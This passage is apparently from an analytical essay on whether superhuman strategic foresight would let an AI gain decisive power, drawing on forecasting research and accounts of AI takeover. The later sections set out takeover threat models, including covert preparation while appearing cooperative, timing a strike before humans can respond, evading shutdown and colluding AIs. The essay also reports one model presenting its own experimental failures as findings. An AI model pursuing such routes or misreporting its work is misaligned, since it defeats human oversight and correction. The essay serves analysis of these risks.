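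The best new position is a weighted average of the old position and the expected values of θ now and in every future period. Each period's weight is a constant fraction of the previous period's. If α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and the actor values each period 5% less than the one before, that fraction is about 0.55. A forecast for ten periods ahead gets about 0.2% of the weight given to current conditions.

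Millner and Heyen also ask how the actor would divide a fixed amount of accuracy between short and long forecasts. The actor would put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into forecasts beyond ten, even if changing position were very expensive. This is because distant events eventually become close, and the actor can then use accurate short forecasts to correct earlier mistakes. A period is the time between forecast updates, so ten periods could be ten days for weather or two and a half years for quarterly inflation forecasts.

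The result means that chaos need not hinder a superhuman planner much if the planner can adapt. But it also weakens the case that superhuman foresight would be decisive. If accurate short forecasts are enough, a rival that has them and adapts quickly loses little by being unable to forecast as far ahead.

The model leaves out decisions that an actor makes only once. The American Economic Association gives the example of a farmer who cannot change crops if the weather turns bad two months after planting. A surprise attack is also hard to reverse. The model also assumes that the actor does not affect its environment, which is reasonable for a small firm but not for a great power whose rivals respond to each move.

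### Which plans chaos excludes

A planner cannot rely on a plan if its success requires one particular outcome of a chaotic process, that outcome lies beyond the prediction horizon, and the planner cannot correct the plan along the way. Such a plan might still succeed by luck. The table applies this test to some examples.

| Plan | Does chaos exclude it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start a year-long chain of exact events with one remark | Yes | The planner cannot correct the chain after the remark |
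| Choose an invasion date six months ahead because the sky will be clear that day | Yes | The weather on that day is beyond the horizon |
| Prepare an invasion and launch it when the three-day forecast is good | No | The plan needs only a short forecast |
| Approach 20 officials to win over at least one | No, if the average rate of agreement is stable | The planner does not need to know who will agree |
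| Guide a negotiation through daily contact | No, while contact lasts | The planner can correct errors before they grow |
| Store enough fuel for the coldest likely winter | No | The plan works in milder winters too |

For most strategic questions, nobody can calculate the planner's horizon, because the formula requires λ and nobody has measured λ for events such as a coup or a trade war. Some of the clearest evidence of chaos in groups of people comes from traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid. AI Impacts is sceptical of claims that financial markets are chaotic, because traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared. The best available evidence about the horizon is how quickly real political forecasts lose accuracy as they extend further into the future.

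## Whether more skill keeps paying off in long-range strategy

Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics between the 1980s and the early 2000s. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. Even over shorter periods, they often did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Tetlock later wrote in *Superforecasting* that he knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious points and lucky hits.

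More skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. In Tetlock's tournaments, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. If a better forecaster could triple that range again, it could forecast about two and a half years ahead, but nobody has shown that the gains continue.

The rate of decay also depends on the subject. A 2023 study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise had given no advantage even at short range. A weapons programme takes years and needs large facilities, which may be why knowledge about it stays useful for longer. But the specialists'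 lead depended on a few events, and it disappeared when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had happened before 2022.

### An AI chief executive or an AI adviser

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the decline in forecast accuracy over longer horizons limits what a superhuman strategist could gain. In the near term, a forecaster who processes more information can beat a simple one by a wide margin. They argue that this advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, because everyone's errors grow until no method does better than a rule of thumb that anyone can use.

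They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones by how soon someone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before the bridge is built, and a programmer can test a program by running it, but nobody can confidently judge a company's ten-year plan until the company has tried it. In this sense, winning a chess game is a short-term goal and taking over the world is a long-term one.

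Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who use short-term AI. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other consisting entirely of AI. Because both firms have the same engineers, the all-AI firm can win only if its chief executive makes better decisions. They expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than a human one, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one.

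The adviser in the first firm has to explain its proposals. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human can check whether market share then rises. The AI chief executive in the second firm might follow a plan that nobody could summarise, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because the player has an answer to every possible reply. The board would have to trust the plan for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do this, or that such plans work in the real world, which is far less orderly than chess.

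The argument depends on how much the adviser's human boss loses by accepting only plans that a human can follow. Barak and Edelman think the loss is small, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Physicists took centuries to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. However, physicists can test quantum mechanics in a laboratory, while nobody can test a long-term strategy in advance, by Barak and Edelman's definition. A clear explanation may therefore persuade the boss without showing that the strategy is sound.

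Chess also shows that the advantage of pairing a human with an AI system may not last. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since much stronger programs appeared, presumably because the human no longer added anything. If the same happened in business, a chief executive who overruled an AI adviser would usually make the decision worse.

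They also doubt that developers could easily train a long-range strategist. A system that receives a reward only at the end of a long task learns little if most attempts fail early. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts get through 100 steps. Since 2022, developers have widely used rewards to train language models on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. The resulting progress fits Barak and Edelman's prediction about AI engineers but doesn't settle their prediction about AI chief executives.

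The argument that more skill eventually adds little to long-range strategy weakens the case for gaining a decisive strategic advantage through foresight more than the case for gaining one through technology. Even if the argument is right, an actor could still pull far ahead through better engineering, hacking or science.

### What the Swedish data show

Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers comes from a study by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, which linked Swedish men's occupations to their scores on army entrance tests. The table gives the average cognitive score and average earnings for several groups, with scores in standard deviations above the mean for all men tested.

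| Occupation | Cognitive score above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

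The leaders generally score lower than the professionals but earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They infer that this ability matters less in jobs with longer horizons.

The differences among chief executives suggest the opposite. Those who run large firms score 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who run the smallest, and earn nearly three times as much. Running a large firm presumably involves longer plans and more people, which should make intelligence less useful by Barak and Edelman's account. Large-firm executives also score almost the same as lawyers.

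Selection could produce the gap in intelligence scores between doctors and executives. Medical schools choose applicants largely by grades, while boards also want experience, contacts and social skills. AI Impacts notes that a trade-off between intelligence and a trait such as charisma would also explain the gap. The scores reflect who gets each job, so finding out whether cleverer executives perform better would require comparing executives who do the same job.

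A simple model of selection fits the Swedish figure without diminishing returns, with every extra point of intelligence raising leadership ability by the same amount. Suppose boards choose the heads of large firms from the top 0.1% of the population on an overall measure of leadership ability, and that intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with that measure. People in the top 0.1% average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in leadership ability, so they would average 0.25 × 3.4, or 0.85, standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, the same as in Sweden.

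Someone with average scores on everything else would need to be about 13.5 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence to match those executives. No human is anywhere near that, so the model's prediction for such a person is pure extrapolation, as is any claim that extra intelligence would stop helping. Human executives also cannot read every document in a company or run a thousand copies of themselves, and an army test does not measure how useful those abilities would be.

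Barak and Edelman reply in part that companies pay chief executives enough to attract cleverer people, if cleverer people would get better results. This would be more convincing if boards could reliably recognise good strategists. They themselves observe that people still disagree about whether some famous executives succeeded, and that Steve Jobs had very different results at Apple and at NeXT.

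Forecasting gives a more direct measure of skill, and there too intelligence explains only part of it. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) notes that IQ predicts human forecasting ability, but not overwhelmingly, and that people can partly learn the skill.

### How much a shrinking advantage is worth

AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in chaotic systems but denies that the gains approach zero. When exact prediction fails, a planner has to rely on rules of thumb, and it is hard to find good ones and know when to use them. People are also bad at many tasks where chaos does not prevent prediction. On this view, the gap between a superintelligence and humans with AI tools would be smaller than many expect but could still be large.

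Tetlock's advice to forecasters supports part of this reply. He suggests working on questions that fall between "clocklike" ones, which simple rules answer well, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer. A question's difficulty does not depend only on its time horizon. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead, while a trader may not be able to predict a share price an hour ahead. A better strategist might gain a lot by finding long-range questions that others wrongly treat as unanswerable.

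Other critics of Barak and Edelman argue that a planner needs to see only one step further than its rivals to take the whole prize. The value of that step depends on how reliable it is. Imagine a contest in which two rivals estimate the same quantity, such as the value of an oilfield, and whoever comes closer takes everything. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the better estimator wins with probability

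(2/π) arctan(σ₂/σ₁)

where σ₁ is its own typical error and σ₂ is its rival's. An estimator whose typical error is 10% smaller wins 53% of the time. One whose error is half its rival's wins 70% of the time, and one whose error is a tenth as large wins 94% of the time. A small advantage can therefore win the entire prize, but in any single contest it barely changes the odds. As with leverage, being one step ahead is decisive when the step is large or the contest repeats many times.

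Barak replied to his critics that if humans were still far from the point of diminishing returns, unusually intelligent people would already have a clear advantage as leaders, and he did not think they did. He admitted he could not rule out a sudden change at some far higher level of ability, but he saw no evidence for one.

Barak and Edelman give a theoretical reason to doubt such a change. Once a simple computer passes a certain threshold, it can in principle carry out any computation, and it is limited by its total resources rather than the complexity of each part. They think humans passed a similar threshold long ago. Since the invention of language, humanity has achieved more by combining many people's work than by producing cleverer individuals. This is a good argument for comparing an AI strategist with a whole society, but it is less reassuring about an AI developer that can also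 add resources by running a million copies of the system.

### Bias, noise and information

How far forecasters can improve depends on what causes their errors. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as always overestimating the chance of war. Noise is random scatter, as when someone looks at the same evidence and puts the chance of an event at 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A forecaster can also lack information, or fail to see what the available information implies.

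In 2021 Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues published the BIN model, which estimates how much bias, information and noise each contribute to differences in forecasting accuracy. They applied it to the tournaments that produced the superforecasters, where training, teamwork and selecting the best performers had all improved accuracy. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, and the rest came about equally from less bias and more information.

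A simplified version shows why less noise can help only so much. Let c be the best forecast anyone could make from a forecaster's information. The forecaster actually gives c plus a constant bias, b, plus random noise with a variance of σ². If the event happens in a fraction π of cases, the expected Brier score is

π(1 − π) − Var(c) + b² + σ²

Var(c), the variance of c, measures how well the information separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Removing all noise reduces σ² to zero, after which noise reduction can bring no further gain. Suppose half of the events happen, and the information points to a chance of either 20% or 80%. With a bias of 5 percentage points and a typical noise of 15, the scores are as follows (lower is better).

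| Forecaster | Best score the information allows | Added by bias | Added by noise | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.160 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.185 |
| Average of ten people with independent noise | 0.160 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.165 |
| AI system with the same information and no bias or noise | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| AI system whose information points to 10% or 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

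The flawless AI system beats one person by 0.025 but the average of ten people by only 0.005, because averaging removes most of the noise. A rival government can average its analysts' forecasts without any advanced technology. To get far ahead of a well-organised rival, an AI system would have to extract more information from the evidence, as in the last row.

As the horizon lengthens, the available information separates the cases less well, so Var(c) shrinks and even a flawless forecaster's score rises towards 0.25 in this example. Noise still worsens forecasts at that range, because a noisy forecaster keeps giving confident answers to questions nobody can answer. This may help explain why simple rules beat Tetlock's experts. An AI strategist could therefore do better than human leaders over long periods partly by recognising what it cannot predict, though a cautious human could copy that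 habit.

### The prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the best-known prediction of such a ceiling, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans with simple automated tools at geopolitical forecasting. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. More broadly, they expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world thinking tasks, mostly those where human slowness matters, as in chess.

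The prediction assumes that people are already close to the limit set by chance. Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low). In the BIN model, calibration is mostly about bias and noise. Their prediction is therefore most interesting as a claim about information, that AI will not find much in the evidence that skilled people miss.

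By autumn 2026 AI had caught up with many of those people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Alexander wrote in November that specialised AI forecasters matched or beat top humans on traditional questions. He estimated that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

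None of this refutes the prediction. A forecaster can win one short tournament partly by luck, and the Cup compares individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor meant teams with tools. The FutureEval tournaments come closest to testing that comparison, and by summer 2026 the bots had matched a panel of professionals but not beaten it. That result fits the prediction, but a brief tie would also occur if AI were about to overtake the professionals.

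Bots went from a clear deficit to parity with people in about a year, which gives some reason to expect AI to pull ahead. There is no obvious reason for such rapid improvement to stop at the human level, unless people are near the limit. But the prediction will be hard to settle, because it does not define a meaningful lead or a simple tool. If the human team may consult an AI forecaster, it can copy the AI's answers and never fall far behind, which would make the prediction nearly impossible to refute. A real rival could do the same if it can rent a similar system.

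The contests' questions also resolve too soon to test Barak and Edelman's claim. An AI system that matches superforecasters on questions about next month might be much better, equally good or worse on questions about 2035. Alexander says researchers' next task is to learn how AI's success declines on other kinds of question.

### Choosing experiments

Research is a partial proxy for long-range strategy, because a researcher makes a series of choices and learns from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The system under test proposed each experiment, and a separate AI agent carried it out. This agent was the same for every system, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on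 one specialised chip.

The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

The time the leading models needed to reach a given result had halved about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

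More thinking may also have helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the margin of error includes no improvement, and it cost 53% more. The model began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment, both useful habits for a strategist.

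*TasteVal* comes close to directly measuring the limit on predictive accuracy. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and repeated 24 of them nine times each to find how much the scores varied by chance. Guessing that an experiment would score the same as the previous one gave an error of 0.608 on their scale, while chance alone would leave an error of at least 0.211. The models closed about half of that gap. They were still well short of the limit on a task where each experiment takes hours, and nobody has made a comparable measurement for politics.

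The tasks gave a clear score after every experiment, which grand strategy does not. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score visible. Still, the result suggests that a planner does much worse when it has to work out for itself whether it is succeeding.

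The models were also worse than the experts at judging results. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. *TasteVal* classified 540 official model submissions and found no genuinely new component in any of them, or in the human ones. It did not test choosing which problem to work on, which is closer to a chief executive's job.

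### Work without a clear score

The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that in October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

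One of those models, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other AI systems and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the systems' abilities. A strategist that made a similar mistake might take its own agents' failure to collect evidence as a sign that an enemy was weak.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer or updated models, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two have similar scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores are evidently a poor guide to how a model handles open-ended work. The models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output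 to better work by humans, which would be dangerous in a strategist that had to compare its plan with someone else's.

Most of these tasks have short horizons, so Barak and Edelman's argument would not by itself predict the failures. *TasteVal* and Epoch's tests seem to differ more in feedback. AI does very well when it can measure its progress, but less well when it has to judge quality for itself. Long-range strategy has both poor feedback and distant results, and neither *TasteVal* nor Epoch's tests cover decisions whose outcomes take years to appear.

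The weakness may not last. Epoch dropped one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models could barely beat the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* in the spring, but by October they won more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty.

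Learning from experience has been harder. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, which suggested that models struggle to improve at a hard task by repeating it. Barak and Edelman had expected most of an AI system's abilities to come from training. They estimated that a worker takes in about two million tokens, or word fragments, a year, while a future AI system might train on a trillion. An AI strategist that struggled to learn from experience would start with enormous knowledge of past conflicts but might adapt slowly when a new one differed from them.

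## Strategic skill in accounts of AI takeover

In most accounts of AI takeover, an AI system gains the decisive strategic advantage for itself and humans lose control. These accounts differ widely on how much strategic skill matters. Bostrom lists it among six abilities that could lead to domination, while some later writers think an AI could take over without being better at strategy than a capable human.

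### Bostrom's six superpowers

An AI system might be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, so *Superintelligence* identifies the abilities, or "superpowers", that would matter most to a system trying to take control of the world. The first two columns of the table follow the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, and the third gives examples of how one superpower could help a system gain others.

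| Superpower | Main uses | How it could lead to others |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | It could build the skills it lacks, such as social skills |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | It could work out which ability to acquire next and who could supply it |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and influencing people's decisions | It could persuade AI researchers to improve it |
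| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure | It could use the hardware for research |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport | It could earn money from its inventions |
| Economic productivity | Earning money | It could pay for computing power and staff |

A system uses strategizing to decide how and when to use the other five superpowers. One that is superb at inventing but poor at strategy might release an invention that helps its rivals more than itself.

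Strategizing matters mainly because there are opponents. Bostrom thinks that an agency with no opponents could take over much of the reachable universe even with only human intelligence, provided it was patient, united and careful to avoid destroying itself.

### Which stages depend on foresight

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. In the first, researchers build a system that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Humans still make the important decisions, so the system needs little foresight.

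In the second stage, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and its intelligence rises very quickly. It may gain any superpowers it lacks. This stage depends much more on skill at AI research, where experiments give fast feedback, than on predicting politics.

The third stage, covert preparation, depends most on foresight. The system makes a long-term plan while appearing cooperative. It has to anticipate, possibly for years, what its developers, governments and any rival systems will do. It also has to judge when it has become strong enough to win, because humans can still stop it if it acts too early.

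In the final stage, the AI carries out the plan openly, relying mostly on the technology and resources it has built up, though it still has to respond to surprises. The scenario therefore requires superhuman foresight mainly for preparation and for one decision about timing. Even there, a system that grew strong enough in the second stage could succeed with mediocre judgment.

### Sotala on expertise and adaptation

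In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala argues that a superhuman strategist wouldn't need a plan for the third stage that allowed for every event in advance. He accepts that the limits on prediction would make such a plan impossible. Chess experts can't work out a winning game from the first move either, but they beat novices by responding better to each position.

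Sotala bases the argument on research into human expertise. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, experts usually recognise a situation as a familiar type and know at once which goals make sense and what should happen next. When a situation is unfamiliar, they run a mental simulation. A firefighter might imagine attaching a rescue harness in several places and see that one of them would injure the person being rescued.

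People typically handle only about three causal factors and six steps in these simulations. In one of Klein's examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%. It rose more slowly, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had said it would be. An AI system could add the government's caution to its model as a fourth factor, and Sotala notes that computer models can already include thousands of factors.

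Considering more factors helps only if the system knows how they affect one another, and people learn this from feedback. Sotala cites a survey of professions which found that weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots develop real expertise, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers generally do not. An intelligence analyst faces a different problem each time and may never find out whether the answer was right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered long-term political forecasting practically impossible to learn, but they thought that in warfare, as in poker, skill improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it.

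Sotala replies that a field can become more predictable as forecasters improve, as happened with weather forecasting, which was once largely guesswork. He also thinks an AI could learn about people from the enormous record of online conversations, much as chess players improve by studying old games and guessing each move before seeing it. This is a reasonable answer for everyday social skills but a weaker one for grand strategy, because the historical record shows only what followed from the choices leaders made, and there are few comparable cases.

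Sotala also gives evidence that more intelligence keeps helping at the top of the human range. In a long-running study of gifted children, 3% of the top quarter later gained tenure at a top-50 US university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter, though both groups were in roughly the top 1% of the population. This counts against a ceiling on academic ability just above the ordinary level. But academic careers are a poor proxy for political leadership, where Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to stop helping.

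The paper concludes that an AI could become a dominant actor within days or weeks. Sotala means that he found no practical minimum for how long this would take, which is a much weaker claim than that such a fast takeover is likely.

### Takeover by numbers

Holden Karnofsky thinks the danger of AI takeover doesn't depend on superintelligence. His 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* supposes that AI systems have roughly human abilities and that, for whatever reason, they work together to overthrow humanity.

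The argument depends on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train a human-level system could run several hundred million copies for a year. His estimate uses figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so their number could reach billions.

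If better methods cut the compute needed for training to a tenth but left the compute needed to run each copy unchanged, the estimated number of copies would also fall to a tenth.

Large numbers of AI copies may also achieve less than expected, because research, armies and factories all have bottlenecks. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, imagines 300,000 copies of an AI researcher thinking at about 50 times human speed. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. Yet they speed up the development of better algorithms only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

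The most obvious objection to Karnofsky's argument is that people could switch off the servers. He agrees that this would make a takeover harder but thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself. That would take strategy, because the AIs would have to choose a moment when humans could no longer respond effectively. Ordinary human skill at strategy might or might not be enough.

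He also considers whether rival companies and governments, each with its own AI systems, would keep one another in check. He argues that they would not if the AIs sided with each other against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total numbers on each side. The argument therefore depends on AIs from different developers sharing a goal, or at least making and keeping a bargain. If many of them remained loyal to their users, most of the advantage in numbers would disappear.

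### Crucial capabilities and early attempts

In *Some conceptual highlights*, Sotala makes a related case against concentrating on superintelligence. He argues that an AI could do great damage if it had only certain abilities, which he calls crucial capabilities, and was poor at everything else. How strong those abilities must be depends on the world's defences and on the actor's position. Anyone authorized to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

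Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which allows complete domination, from a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe. He argues that looking only at complete domination may be unwise, because an AI could kill hundreds of millions of people and then lose without ever having had a decisive strategic advantage.

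An AI might attempt a takeover that will probably fail even if it forecasts its own chances correctly. Suppose it has a 10% chance of succeeding now. In a year it would have a 40% chance if no rival AI had moved first, but there is an 80% chance that one will and end the opportunity. Waiting gives it a 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% chance, so it does better by acting now. In this situation, good foresight makes a catastrophe more likely without making the AI dominant.

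One of his other scenarios needs hardly any strategy from the AI. Companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems because the systems are profitable and perform well, until AI makes all the decisions. People know this is risky, but too much depends on the systems for anyone to remove them.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans would by default lose control of a superhuman AI, and that this would threaten humanity's survival (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*).

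Their account of the conflict, in the chapter "We'd Lose", relies mostly on technology. The chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the questions the chapter answers, including whether the technologies it imagines are physically possible and whether a superintelligence would take a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Strategy has a simpler role in the argument, which is that the AI must not start a fight before it can win. They assume that a superintelligence would get this right.

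This leads to the account's central claim about safety, that developers' safety methods have to work the first time they really matter. The AI is at first too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, but after some point it would succeed if it tried. An AI with a poor sense of timing would be less dangerous on this account, because it might attack while humans could still defeat it and learn from the attempt.

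### AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives strategy a larger role. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI system Agent-4 has goals that conflict with the company's. Researchers find evidence of this and ask the company to stop using the system. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue. In one of the two endings, Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests.

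Agent-5 is better at company politics than any group of humans. By December 2027 it is advising senior officials, who find it more useful than any employee they have ever had. It could plausibly seize power openly at this stage, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it keeps gaining influence through existing institutions, mostly within the rules. In the scenario, that December is probably the last month in which humans have a realistic chance of keeping control.

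AI 2027 describes Agent-5 as predicting events better and reacting to them faster than human lobbyists do. But it also notes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist, because the officials already want to believe that the system is safe, fear losing to China, and find its advice extremely valuable.

However, the remark covers only political skill. Agent-5 still needs superhuman ability in AI research and must produce inventions that make governments want to rely on it. The scenario therefore shows only how an AI might take over without superhuman strategy when it has superhuman ability in other areas.

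The outcome also depends on the committee's vote. In the other ending, which starts from the same point, the company slows down and humans stay in control. If two committee members had changed their votes, Agent-4's plans would have been much less likely to succeed, however good they were.

### Measuring action instead of reasoning

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for strategically superhuman agents in order to identify the point at which humans would lose control. The post argues that existential risk from AI agents will arrive no sooner than agents that match humans at real-world strategy, and probably soon afterwards. Other milestones include abilities that hardly matter, such as solving a Rubik's Cube, which an agent could pay someone else to do.

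The standard covers resources and access as well as reasoning, so an AI that is confined to a perfect simulation and cannot affect the outside world has no strategic power, however well it reasons. The post expresses particular concern about developers who try to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs demand strategic skill and also provide resources and access.

Anyone testing an AI system against this standard therefore needs to know how much money the system controls, which equipment it can operate and who follows its advice. Limiting any of these could keep the system below the threshold even if it is an excellent strategist.

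A commenter pointed out that the best human groups will use AI too, so an agent might never overtake them even if it became extremely capable. The post's author agreed that this was possible but thought agents could adopt most of the aids these groups use. Exceptions would include brain-computer implants and genetic enhancement, which can improve only people.

### Is superhuman strategy necessary?

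Superhuman strategy does not seem necessary for a takeover. A system could rely on far better technology, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, or AI systems could win because there are so many of them. People could also gradually hand over control because doing so is profitable.

Each route replaces strategic superiority with another large assumption. The route through technology requires inventions that nobody has made yet. The route through numbers requires AIs to cooperate against humans, and a gradual handover requires people to keep giving up authority after the risk is clear. A system also needs at least ordinary strategic competence to exploit any of these conditions, except perhaps in a handover that humans carry out themselves.

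### Is it sufficient?

Superhuman reasoning is not enough for an AI takeover without resources, so the harder question is whether a system that starts with few resources could use its skill to acquire what it lacks.

Readers of *Superintelligence 7* discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a possible precedent. Cortés and Pizarro each arrived with a few hundred men and defeated a state of millions. Others replied that the Spanish had also brought diseases they were immune to, and that many local people had joined them. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have human allies too. The conquests show that a small force can win by exploiting divisions among its opponents. But the Spanish also had superior weapons, so the cases can't show how much they would have achieved through strategy alone.

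The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence would bring a comparable gain in power. In his review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet that earlier growth made no animal dominant. He suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and a human might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse than the one Bostrom describes, between a human and a mouse.

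Early success might also provoke a response. One participant in that discussion worried about a trading AI that acquired trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets, or make people trade in person, before tolerating such dominance. Christiano similarly thought a state was more likely to confiscate a dominant AI company's assets than the company was to steal the world's. He made an exception for a very rapid and unexpected jump in ability, which would leave others no time to react.

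AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which superhuman foresight is not enough. It changes *AI 2027* so that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. Agent-4 has superhuman predictive abilities and anticipates that its developers may discover its goals. They do, and the President orders them to shut it down. Copies survive abroad, and Agent-4 joins forces with a Chinese system, but together they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. Waiting would reduce their chances, because a third system, Elara-3, has far more computing power and will soon overtake them.

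They therefore bargain. Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States, accepts a deal that leaves Earth alone but gives the other two systems three quarters of the resources in space. An AI that cared only about its expected share would prefer any offer above 10% to a fight with a 10% chance of winning everything. The two systems get far more than 10% because Elara-3 wants to avoid mass deaths and would rather have a guaranteed quarter than risk losing everything. A tougher negotiator might have conceded much less.

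The 10% figure is the scenario author's judgement, so it isn't evidence about real systems, but it does show that an AI with excellent foresight could correctly conclude that it was too weak to win. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won outright, or a world war might have followed.

### Whether the scenarios assume their conclusion

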